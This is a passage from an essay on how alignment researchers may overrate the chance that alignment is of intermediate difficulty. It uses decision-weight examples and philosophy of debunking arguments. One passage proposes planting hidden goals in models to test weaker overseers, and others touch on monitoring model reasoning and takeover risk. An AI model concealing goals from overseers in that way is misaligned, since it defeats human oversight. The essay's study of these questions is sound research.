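Ladish (2022) accepted most of this in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, but found the slogan depressing. He took his own slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better if she works out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and plays as though one of them will come, even though she knows it probably won't.

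Ladish said he was recommending the same strategy as Yudkowsky with a different attitude. He advised against betting on one unlikely scheme, but conceded that his slogan might encourage people to do so. In real life, people don't know what is in the deck, so playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time looking for them.

He also distinguished convenient assumptions from conditions that any successful plan must meet. Suppose survival requires good alignment methods, careful companies and enough time, each with an independent 30 percent chance. A researcher who raises the chance of good methods to 40 percent raises the chance of survival from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. She can work on methods as if the other two conditions will be met, as long as she remembers that the chance of both is only 9 percent.

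The main objection in the discussion was that alignment researchers, unlike card players, do not know their outs. A researcher pursuing the one she can see may damage others she never noticed. One commenter added that if an out amounts to "things will not be as bad as I think", generally sensible moves are better than a special plan. Another worried that drastic ways of buying time would look reasonable to anyone who had quietly assumed that nobody else would find a solution. Only a few people would need to reason like this to cause trouble, because it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but thought that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly. He worried more about discouragement, and said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had hurt their motivation.

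### Working on the hard version

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, considered people who act as if alignment is easy because otherwise we are doomed. By "hard" alignment she meant the problem MIRI had traditionally worked on, which is stopping powerful AI agents from pursuing goals that destroy everything people value. Alignment is "easy" if some of the assumptions behind that picture are wrong. She proposed multiplying the probability of each case by the value one could achieve in it, then comparing the results. She concluded that she should keep working on the hard case because she thought it was likely enough and her plan for it was workable enough.

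That is the decision-weight calculation with two levels. In an invented example, "hard" has an 80 percent chance and Leake's work would add 1 point there, which contributes 0.8. "Easy" has a 20 percent chance and her work would add 3 points there, which contributes 0.6, so she should stay with the hard problem. If "hard" had a 60 percent chance, the answer would reverse, so saying "we're doomed otherwise" does not settle the matter. Leake's conclusion also depends on her estimate of her own plan, which could be too generous even if her probabilities are right.

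Some of Leake's readers didn't need to pretend alignment was looking easier. They thought it really was, because language models were learning human concepts and new training methods seemed promising. They disagreed with her about the probabilities, and evidence could in principle settle that disagreement.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also made a forecast rather than a working assumption. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the safety field barely grew and had no surprising insights. He thought that aligning roughly human-level systems might be trivial or extremely hard, and that the world was in the zone "where marginal effort is most valuable".

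Karnofsky's uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself establish that last claim. His better argument is that many ordinary measures, such as standards, monitoring and security, could turn moderate luck into success. He suspected that the opposing view, that only a miracle or a brilliant idea can help, was self-serving for people who would rather do pure research than deal with regulators and public relations.

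### When it is safe to plan on an assumption

Ladish and Leake are right that a researcher may work on a case she thinks unlikely, but Yudkowsky is also right that people who do this tend to lose track of how many unlikely assumptions they have made. Planning on an assumption is sound as long as the planner remembers how likely it is and takes into account what her actions will do if it is false.

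The second condition matters more for some plans than for others. If an interpretability project assumes intermediate difficulty and the problem turns out to be hopeless, the project has wasted some time and money. A company that speeds up AI development to pay for safety research could make success less likely if the same assumption is wrong. Suppose its strategy raises the chance of success by 2 points if alignment is intermediate, lowers it by 3 points if alignment is hard, and makes no difference if it is easy. With credences of 30, 50 and 20 percent in those three cases, the strategy lowers the overall chance of success by 0.9 points, but anyone who considers only the intermediate case will think it helps.

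A reader can check any research plan in four steps:

1. Write down each assumption the plan needs, with its probability given the ones before it, and multiply them.
2. For each assumption, work out what the plan would do if it were false, including any harm.
3. Compare the result with the best plan that needs fewer assumptions.
4. Ask the planner why she gives the main assumption the probability she does, and what would lower it. If she plans to catch dangerous models by reading their written reasoning, for example, her probability should fall when newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If she answers that her work would be pointless otherwise, she has given a reason for choosing the plan but no reason to believe the assumption.

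## What the error does to estimates of marginal value

A researcher who believes such an assumption anyway will overestimate the value of her work, and the threshold model shows by how much. The expected value of a little more work is proportional to f(x), the density of her beliefs at the available effort. If that density is three times what the evidence supports, and she is right about everything else, she values her work at three times its real worth. The researcher in the earlier comparison who gave the intermediate zone 30 percent instead of 10 makes this mistake.

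A mistake about x can multiply the error. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Lizka, 2025), a guide to rough estimates of how valuable a cause is, describes an "insider's curse", in which people overlook work from sources they don't know well. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, so a researcher who notices only half of the relevant work overestimates that value by a factor of two. If she also overestimates the density by a factor of three, her estimate is six times too high.

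### Using the value to support the belief

Suppose the biased researcher tells a funder that her work has a 3 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. He asks why he should think alignment is of intermediate difficulty, and she answers that research on an easy or hopeless problem could not be this valuable. Her answer is circular, because she got the 3 in 10,000 by multiplying her 30 percent probability of intermediate difficulty by her one-thousandth share of the extra work. Her estimate therefore gives the funder no independent evidence for the 30 percent.

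Circular reasoning is harder to spot when it is spread across several people. A funder publishes an estimate of marginal value, a careers adviser quotes it, and a student concludes that a field with such high returns must be close to a solution. Lizka uses the term "conclusion-laundering" for a calculation that repeats its author's opinion in numbers. The estimate would be evidence about difficulty only if someone had reached it without assuming how hard the problem is, such as by measuring how much past research had lowered the risk.

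### Three worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how the error can change a decision. Alignment is easy, intermediate or hard. A unit of research and a unit of work toward a pause in AI development cost the same, but they raise the chance of success by different amounts, in percentage points:

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a unit of research | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
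| Gain from a unit of pause work | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The evidence supports credences of 30, 20 and 50 percent. Research is then worth

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.48 points

and pause work is worth

0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60 points.

The next table shows the same calculation for a researcher who overestimates the probability of the intermediate world and a campaigner who overestimates the probability of the hard one, where a pause does the most good.

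| Credences (easy, intermediate, hard) | Research | Pause work |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports: 30%, 20%, 50% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Biased researcher: 15%, 60%, 25% | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Biased campaigner: 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The researcher wrongly ranks her own work above the pause. Almost all of her error is in her estimate for her own work, since her figure for the pause is only 8 percent too low. A much smaller bias would also have reversed the ranking. If the easy and hard worlds keep their ratio of 3 to 5, research ranks above the pause once she gives the intermediate world a probability of more than about 26 percent, which is 6 points above what the evidence supports. The shift of about 3.6 points that Schwardmann and colleagues found in debaters would not have reversed it.

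She overstates the value of research by a factor of 2.6, but by choosing it she gives up only 0.12 of the 0.60 points she could have added, or a fifth.

The campaigner chooses correctly, though he thinks pause work is nearly three times as good as research when it is only 1.25 times as good. With different evidence, his bias would lead him to the wrong choice too. If the evidence supported 30, 35 and 35 percent, research would be worth 0.77 points and pause work 0.53. A campaigner who believed 15, 15 and 70 percent would value research at 0.39 points and pause work at 0.78, and would choose pause work.

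Dickens makes this kind of comparison in *Where I am donating in 2024*. He prefers policy work, especially advocacy for a pause or slowdown, because he sees a disturbingly high probability that research won't solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives. That reason alone doesn't establish how much extra advocacy would change what governments do. In the example, if a unit of pause work added half a point in the hard world instead of a full point, research would score higher on the sound credences, 0.48 to 0.35.

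### Careers, grants and laboratories

A graduate choosing a career usually has to pick one option. If she could add the equivalent of 0.8 points in another field, the biased estimate of 1.24 would lead her to choose alignment research, where she would actually add 0.48. However, her talents may matter more than this error. A reader of Kwa's essay on tractability thought it would be surprising if people's suitability for different jobs varied a hundredfold, but even a fivefold difference would outweigh the bias in this example.

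Funders can limit the damage by dividing their money between the two approaches. Suppose a unit means doubling the spending on either approach, and each doubling adds as much value as the previous one. The best split is then proportional to the two values, which gives research 44 percent of the money on the sound credences and 69 percent on the biased researcher's. Using her split when the sound credences are right does as much harm as losing about 12 percent of the budget.

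A funder does worse if he asks each group what its own work is worth. The researcher answers 1.24 and the campaigner answers 0.85, so the funder ranks research first, although it ranks second on the evidence. Both exaggerate, but the campaigner has less room to exaggerate because his favoured world already has a probability of one half on the evidence. Asking people to rate their own work may therefore favour agendas that depend on the least likely worlds.

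The error can make a harmful strategy look helpful to a laboratory that speeds up AI development to pay for safety research. The strategy described earlier raises the chance of success by 2 points if alignment is of intermediate difficulty and lowers it by 3 if alignment is hard. On average, it lowers the chance by 1.1 points under the sound credences but appears to raise it by 0.45 points under the biased researcher's credences. A graduate who makes this mistake mostly wastes her own time, while a laboratory that makes it puts everyone else at greater risk.

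Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged the risk of speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it had used its first Claude model for safety research before releasing any version to the public. It also said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise. If the company followed that rule strictly, it would avoid the mistake in the example.

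Commercial pressure makes the rule hard to follow. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter described the usual argument that safety research needs large models, which need a lot of money, and that raising the money seems to require product releases and deals with big technology companies. Each step can look reasonable, but the commenter thought the result was a faster race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

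### When the error does no harm

The bias often doesn't affect a choice between two projects of the same kind. If one interpretability project would add 2 points in the intermediate world, another would add 1.5, and neither would do anything elsewhere, the first is better however likely that world is. So a biased researcher may run her agenda well while overestimating its overall value.

People who disagree about the risk can also agree on some larger decisions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator that wants more for safety can take it from either of the other two. Customers are the better source if they would get more than about 63.5 percent of the computing power once development is complete. Below that, the regulator should take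 some from capability research too.

That threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent. Only the benefit differs, since taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent in the first case and from 25 to 14 percent in the second. People who disagree threefold about the danger could therefore agree on where the extra computing power for safety should come from. They would still need to agree on how much it improves safety, because the threshold depends on that, and a biased safety researcher is likely to overestimate it.

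High stakes can also keep work worthwhile after a large correction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life, which makes removing a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. He assumes that AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction over about a decade, that unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even ignoring future generations.

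If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best amount to spend would fall to 5.9 percent of GDP, which is still very large. If it could eliminate only a tenth, the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but it was zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. So a threefold overestimate of effectiveness would often leave the case for spending intact. That case doesn't show that the money should go to alignment research, since Jones counts spending on anything that lowers the risk.

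### "Keep working for the 1 percent"

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* (2025) describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people this, they replied that he surely wasn't more than 99 percent sure, and asked whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the last 1 percent. The piece agrees that 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important".

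The three-world example gives a similar figure. Under the sound credences, the intermediate world contributes 0.40 of the 0.48 points that a unit of research is worth. If the easy world gets 99 percent and the other two share the rest in the same ratio, the intermediate world contributes about 0.006 points, a seventyfold drop. Most of the remaining 1 percent goes to the hard world, where the researcher's work does little, so he should not count all of it in his favour.

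It may still be true that someone should do the work. Jones's baseline risk is also 1 percent, and it justifies a great deal of spending if the spending is reasonably effective. But the researcher has to choose between alignment and other problems whose stakes may be just as large. The post mentions how society will use advanced AI, how to keep it secure, and how to avoid mistreating AI systems that might be sentient. He is presumably less than 99 percent sure that those will go well, too, so the argument applies equally to them and cannot show that he should choose alignment.

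Readers of the post made the better objection that most informed people don't expect alignment to be solved by default. The author agreed that someone might personally feel 99 percent sure that it will be, but should be considerably less sure after considering other people's views. If the researcher gave equal weight to his own view and to the sound credences, he would put the chance that alignment is not easy at 35 percent. That would restore about half of the lost value, and he would be changing his probabilities instead of ignoring them.

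The author also worried that people who plan only for a sudden, difficult transition may favour drastic plans, such as building one dominant AI project that is supposed to be safer than its rivals. Cooperation tends to be more useful in worlds where alignment is easier, and plans made for those worlds are likely to do less damage if they fail.

### Can tractability differ that much?

A researcher might also argue that an error about difficulty can't do much damage, because problems differ less in tractability than in size. Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* seems to support this, since it puts most problems worth considering within a factor of ten of a typical one, in either direction.

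That leaves a hundredfold range, and a threefold error was enough to reverse the ranking of research and a pause. The large stakes of alignment don't help rank the two, since they are the same for both.

The argument for logarithmic returns also applies only when people know little about the problem. A commenter on Kwa's essay gave COVID-19 vaccines as a case where people knew too much for it to apply. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have vaccinated the world, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. A researcher who puts 60 percent on intermediate difficulty is claiming to know something about alignment's structure. She needs evidence for that claim, and she can't also use an argument meant for people who have no such evidence.

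Kwa excludes problems that nobody knows how to attack, and quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said his colleagues at Bell Labs ignored time travel and antigravity for this reason. Another commenter noted that MIRI sees no promising way to attack the core of alignment. If MIRI is right, research may be far less tractable than Kwa's range allows.

Lizka adds that an approach may solve only part of a problem, however much money it gets, and doubts that technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero. Widening the goal can hide this limit. If a researcher redefines "aligning AI" as "making the arrival of AI go well", the problem may look 1,000 times more important. If she then assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, her work looks at least ten times more valuable, even though it hasn't changed.

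### How to discount

The simplest correction is to mix one's own credences with a wide distribution. Suppose the possible difficulties cover six orders of magnitude and the intermediate world takes up one of them. Spreading credence evenly gives that world 17 percent. If the biased researcher averages this with her own 60 percent, she gets 38 percent. With the remainder split 3 to 5 as before, her estimate of research's value falls from 1.24 to 0.83 points, while the pause is worth 0.58.

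So halfway is not enough to restore the right ranking. The pause comes out ahead only if she gives her own view about a fifth of the weight or less. No formula determines how much weight her view deserves, but her 60 percent is twice the limit in Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* suggests that one way to support a high value is to have an approach that could plausibly work and an explanation of why nobody else would pursue it.

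Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) suggests roughly how large a discount for uncertainty should be. A lobbyist might give a bill an even chance of passing a city council because the members are undecided, or because they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision the lobbyist doesn't know. A good argument may change the outcome in the first case but probably won't in the second.

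In Forethought's model, a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, α. If the real chance of success is p, the effort adds about α · p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For someone who doesn't know p, the expected gain is

α · [m(1 − m) − Var(p)]

where m is her average estimate of p and Var(p) is the variance of her beliefs about it.

Suppose someone's average estimate of p is 50 percent. If she is certain that p is 50 percent, the expected gain is 0.25α. If she thinks every value of p is equally likely, the gain is a third lower, about 0.17α. If she uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard bowl-shaped distribution with much of its probability near 0 and 1, the gain is 0.125α, half of what it is when she is certain. The gain is zero only if she is sure that the outcome is already settled one way or the other.

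Forethought applied the model to the chance that a surviving civilisation goes on to flourish, and a very wide distribution cut the value of working on it by about 60 percent. The author found such penalties strikingly small. The model assumes that effort shifts the log-odds equally in easy and hard cases, which may be false for alignment. But if that assumption is roughly right, someone who has been assuming a 50 percent chance of success should cut her estimate of the work's value by perhaps half for this reason, and would need another argument to cut it a hundredfold.

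She should also calculate the value separately for each world before averaging. In a puzzle from *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a box contains either a nearly impossible problem with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize, with equal probability. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes with the problem that almost nobody can solve. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of solving the problem, about one half, wrongly gives $250. The same mistake is possible in alignment if the danger is greatest in the worlds where research helps least.

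Anyone publishing an estimate can give the result under several distributions and state the probability at which the decision changes. "Research is better if you give the intermediate world more than 26 percent" is more useful to funders than "research is worth 1.24 points", because they can compare the threshold with their own view. Lizka advises testing whole worldviews instead of changing one number at a time. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly ordinary engineering will give the easy world more probability, and will probably also expect more from research and less from a pause, so changing only the probabilities would understate how far their conclusion differs.

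### Paying to find out

When the ranking depends on which world is real, it can be worth paying to find out. Someone who knew would do research in the easy and intermediate worlds and work toward a pause in the hard one. On the sound credences, that is worth

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93 points

for each unit of work, compared with 0.60 for always working on the pause.

Suppose a funder can pay for ten units of work, and a study of how hard alignment is would take one of them. If the study settled the question, the other nine units would be worth 8.4 points in total, compared with 6.0 for ten units of pause work. The study would be worth funding even if it provided only a fifth of the benefit of full knowledge. Given the biased researcher's credences, it would have to provide about three-fifths, so her bias makes her too reluctant to fund work that could correct it.

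Anthropic called learning which scenario we are in one of its top priorities. But a study is informative only if the easy and hard worlds would produce different results, and we would expect current models to follow instructions in both. A better test would plant hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models and ask the same weaker overseers to find them. If the overseers' success rate held steady as the models became more capable, the hard world would become less likely. If it fell sharply, and better methods of oversight did not restore it, the funder would have a reason to move money from research to supporting a pause.

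## Whether the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Until someone runs such a test, nobody can show that alignment researchers are wrong by comparing their estimates with the real difficulty. Critics can still object to how the researchers arrived at those estimates. Philosophers call this kind of objection a debunking argument. For alignment, it has three premises:

1. Alignment researchers would tend to think the problem is of intermediate difficulty whether or not it is.
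2. A belief that people would hold whether or not it is true does not track the truth.
3. Anyone who learns that her belief does not track the truth should become less confident in it.

If all three are true, alignment researchers should put less probability on the intermediate zone.

### Would researchers believe it anyway?

Self-selection can make a field's average estimate of a problem's difficulty almost independent of the true difficulty, even though each member's estimate depends on it. In the entry model, a ten-thousandfold rise in the true difficulty only about doubled the insiders' average estimate. Suppose alignment needs 100 times the available effort, and one recruit, through an honest error, thinks it needs about three times the available effort. She joins. If alignment had needed only the available effort, the same error would have led her to estimate about a thirtieth of that,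 and she would have found another job. Someone whose error ran the other way would have joined instead, so the field's average would have changed little.

Motives are different because they could change what she herself believes. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* applies this worry to people who work on AI risk. According to the essay, correct answers are rewarding on average, but so are answers that one's peers like, so each belief partly reflects how comfortable it was to reach. If so, the recruit might have talked herself into believing that alignment is of intermediate difficulty even if it were easy. The experiments on debaters and negotiators suggest that people lean toward the answer that suits them, but not that they ignore the evidence.

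How much a researcher's belief should move a reader depends on how biased researchers are. Suppose a reader gives intermediate difficulty a 20 percent chance and then hears that a researcher believes in it. If researchers believe it 90 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, the reader should raise his estimate to 43 percent. If they instead believe it 85 percent of the time when it is false, he should raise it only to 21 percent. If they would believe it equally often either way, he should stay at 20 percent. Showing that bias produced the researcher's belief removes the support her opinion would have given, but it is not evidence that she is wrong.

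### Harmless causes

Nearly every belief has some cause that has no bearing on whether it is true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that he would not believe Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His choice of subject has nothing to do with Hume's date of birth, but that is no reason for doubt, since studying philosophy is a good way to learn such things. Similarly, a researcher who believes that a training method breaks down in larger models may believe it only because she happened to take a job where she saw it happen.

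White does accept that some origins give a person reason to doubt a belief. If she learned that a coin flip in her head had determined her moral belief, she should lose confidence in it, because she was not really reasoning. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip changes the case so that the coin only decides which conclusion she will look for arguments to support. She then does reason, and perhaps finds the best arguments available for that side, but learning about the coin is just as disturbing. Something similar happened to the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study, who were randomly assigned sides and came to favour them.

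White also argues that disagreement among informed people is already a reason for caution, and that this reason is no stronger if their answers line up with their backgrounds or interests. Worsnip disagrees, because random disagreement suggests at most that one side has reasoned badly, while a match between people's answers and their interests suggests that both sides may have.

Worsnip seems right about his own examples, such as the billionaire who has come to believe, on sophisticated grounds, that income tax is theft. It would be quite a coincidence if unbiased reasoning had led him to the conclusion that saves him the most money. But he did not become a billionaire because he objected to income tax, whereas many alignment researchers chose their work because of what they believed about alignment. It is therefore much less of a coincidence that their beliefs make their work matter.

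### Independent reasons to think oneself mistaken

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives a rule for telling harmful origins from harmless ones. In her example, a participant watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for sick elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell the participant that half of the group saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them toward a particular reading of the data. The participant cannot reasonably use her judgment that pet therapy works as evidence that she saw the other video, because that judgment is in doubt.

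Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable, because it leads to general scepticism. In alignment, the stricter rule would require almost everyone to revise their beliefs, including people who think the problem is easy or hopeless, because nobody has a record of estimating D correctly.

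Vavova's main real example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world. Harvard students tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen thought the two schools equally good. Vavova argues that if the question has a right answer, one school was misleading its students, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have been less confident. He could have kept his view if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic and so more likely to sway students who hadn't been persuaded by the arguments.

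An alignment researcher who chose her agenda because of her beliefs is not in Cohen's position. But suppose a student joined an interpretability group because it had the only vacancy, and five years later she thinks alignment is about as hard a problem as interpretability can solve. She knows that if a decision theorist had taken her on instead, she would probably think the answer lies in decision theory. Unless she has an independent reason to trust her own group more, she should lower her confidence.

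Vavova offers no general formula for how far to revise. If a researcher gives the intermediate zone 30 percent, and thinks there is an even chance that her motives have raised that figure from 10 percent, then 20 percent is a reasonable compromise. But this assumes that she knows which way her motives have biased her, and Vavova notes that people can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. A researcher who wants to be needed also wants to be safe, and wanting to be safe biases her toward believing the problem is easy, so her 30 percent could even be too low.

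### Desire and upbringing

In *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures focus on the influence of desire, which they regard as a more serious threat than the influence of upbringing. A person's upbringing may lead her toward the truth or away from it, and she has to find out which, whereas a desire for a particular conclusion pushes her toward that conclusion whatever the evidence.

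Yim (2023) draws a similar contrast between upbringing and desire in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*. Growing up in a particular culture doesn't make a person's beliefs true, but without it she would have no concepts for handling information, and a desire provides no such standards. An alignment researcher's training resembles an upbringing in this respect. Five years in an interpretability group may have given her the group's blind spots, but she also learned there how to read a model's internal activity. She could hardly judge the evidence without that skill, and she didn't get it from wanting to be needed.

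This makes some accusations much stronger than others. "You only think that because you trained at MIRI" is weak unless the critic can say what was wrong with the training. "You only think that because you need your work to matter" would be serious if true, but it is harder to establish, because other people can't observe the wish affecting the belief and, according to Kunda, the person who has the wish usually can't either.

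### A researcher with good arguments

A researcher accused of bias will usually answer that she has arguments, and that critics should show what is wrong with them. Worsnip considers a version of this defence, taken from the philosopher Eyal Tal, which concludes that she can ignore the accusation whether or not her evidence supports her estimate. If it does, the accusation is misleading. If it doesn't, the accusation is superfluous, because she should already have dropped the estimate.

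Worsnip replies that this works only for someone who can tell without error what her evidence supports. Such a person would learn nothing from a warning about bias, but an ordinary researcher may have misjudged her evidence without noticing, in which case the warning is useful even though it tells her to do what she should have done anyway. White recommends that she recheck her arguments, but Worsnip points out that the same motive may affect her second look. One would also expect a motivated reasoner to have good arguments, or seem to.

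Critics also cannot always do as she asks. In Worsnip's cases, people often go wrong by giving some evidence slightly too much weight and other evidence slightly too little, and it is hard to show exactly how much each piece deserves. Similarly, an estimate of D can be too high even if every claim in the argument for intermediate difficulty is true.

If an alignment researcher bases her estimate of the problem's difficulty on a proof, or on an experiment that others have repeated, her motives no longer matter, because people without those motives can check the result. If her estimate rests on her overall impression of twenty papers, her motives matter a good deal, because nobody else can inspect that impression. According to Worsnip, Avnur and Scott-Kakures concede something similar, that evidence of bias counts against the way a person holds a belief but not against the support her evidence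 gives it. The researcher's arguments may still be good enough to persuade a funder who has checked them, even if she should trust her own verdict on them less.

### The genetic fallacy and accusations on every side

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. "Alignment researchers want the problem to be solvable, so it isn't" is plainly an example. According to Worsnip, it is not a fallacy to ask whether a person's motives make her belief less rational. The distinction is sound, but people easily lose it in an argument, and critics often go from trusting a researcher less to believing the opposite of what she said.

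Accusations of bias are also easy to make and hard to disprove, and a field that settled disputes with them would argue about its members' characters instead of studying models.

People can also make this accusation against anyone. Employees of AI companies benefit if alignment is easy, and someone who calls it hopeless may be protecting a reputation for foresight or excusing himself from difficult work. Worsnip himself thinks that when people on every side of a dispute hold beliefs that match their interests, all sides are likely to be biased.

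If the accusation of bias is equally strong against everyone, it gives no reason to prefer one answer. Suppose a reader starts with the credences from the earlier three-world example, 30 percent for easy, 20 for intermediate and 50 for hard. He hears a spokesperson for each view and decides that each would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, so his credences should not change. Now suppose he dismisses the alignment researcher and the pessimist as biased, but thinks the optimist is twice as likely to call alignment easy if it is easy as if it is not. His credences become 46, 15 and 38 percent. This shift toward "easy" comes entirely from his choice of whom to accuse, though he may think he has only corrected for bias.

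If the accusation of bias applies equally to both sides, people are left with the evidence they can check for themselves and a good deal of uncertainty. This weakens the case for giving the intermediate zone 60 percent on the strength of a researcher's own judgment, and equally the case for giving it 1 percent out of certainty that alignment is easy. Someone who holds the 1 percent view should raise his figure.

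### The prior against unusual influence

Another reason for suspicion does not depend on anyone's motives. In "Are we living at the hinge of history?", the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether we live at the most influential time there will ever be. By influence he means how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. The answer matters to donors because, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, a dollar growing at 5 percent a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. Spending it now makes sense only if present opportunities are much better than future ones.

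MacAskill argues that the prior probability that we live at the most influential time is very low, because we should reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who will ever live. If history lasts 10,000 centuries with equal populations, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living in the most influential one. He adds that people's influence has grown with their knowledge, so we should expect later generations to have more influence. If an argument leads us to conclude that we live at the most influential time, he writes, "we should think it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong". *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* (2020), which quotes this, also suggests that people who think existential risks deserve more attention may subconsciously collect arguments for that conclusion.

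In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence. An alignment researcher can also reply that her work only has to do more good than the other jobs open to her, which is a much weaker claim than that it comes at the most influential moment in history.

A low prior is also easy to overcome with evidence that rarely gives false alarms. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is exceptionally influential, and that a certain way of reasoning correctly identifies such a job 90 percent of the time. If the same reasoning also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of ordinary jobs, someone who concludes that her job is exceptionally influential has less than a 2 percent chance of being right. If it gives a false alarm for only one ordinary job in 10,000, she has a 90 percent chance. Long chains of argument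 about the future of AI are probably closer to the first case, while counting the people who work on a problem is closer to the second.

Her best reply relies on how few people work on alignment, which she can verify without trusting her own judgment of how hard the problem is, although AI agents now add to the work. Neglected problems offer unusual influence. With logarithmic returns, an extra person in a field of 1,000 does 100 times as much as an extra person in a field of 100,000, if the stakes and the spread of beliefs about difficulty are the same.

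The small number of people working on alignment is a good reason to think a researcher's work is valuable, but not a reason to think alignment is of intermediate difficulty. That reason would hold even for someone who spread her credence about how hard the problem is evenly over six orders of magnitude, so it doesn't justify a researcher's high credence in intermediate difficulty.

### Whether a biased belief may be worth keeping

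Perhaps some biased beliefs do enough good to be worth having. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, report that people sometimes approve of motivated thinking. This approval doesn't show that motivated thinking is justified, but philosophers have defended limited versions of the view that it can be.

The best known defence of letting hopes shape beliefs is William James's "The Will to Believe" (1896), a reply to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong. James argued that people may let their hopes decide when evidence cannot settle a question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options seem believable to the person, and forced if she cannot avoid choosing. He added that some things come true only if people believe in them first. In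 his example, a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, they would all resist, and robbers would stop trying to loot trains.

Belief could help alignment in a similar way, but only by increasing x, the available effort, if hope keeps people working. It would not change D. If hope led the field to do 10 percent more work, someone with credence spread evenly over six orders of magnitude should expect the chance of success to rise by about 0.7 percentage points, which may be worth having given the stakes.

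But James requires the choice to be forced, and this one is not, because a researcher can plan for intermediate difficulty without believing in it. There is also evidence on the question, though it is too limited to settle it.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul make a more modest proposal in "Grit" (2019). People who pursue long and difficult goals meet many setbacks, each of which is real evidence that they will fail. If they lost confidence as readily as a detached observer would, many would give up on projects they could have finished. Morton and Paul argue that such a person may reasonably demand more evidence than the observer does before concluding that she will fail, though enough evidence should still change her mind. They think this higher standard may be irrational for people with few resources, who can't risk persisting with a failing plan.

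This permission fits alignment research well in some ways. Progress is slow, early failures are common, and an agenda that its supporters drop after the first bad year will never get a fair test. But the permission covers only half of the suspected bias. It lets a researcher resist the conclusion that her problem is hopeless, but gives her no reason to resist the conclusion that it is easy, since an easy problem can be solved without her and leaves her nothing to persevere against. Time may also be short, which makes the field more like people who cannot risk staying with a failing plan.

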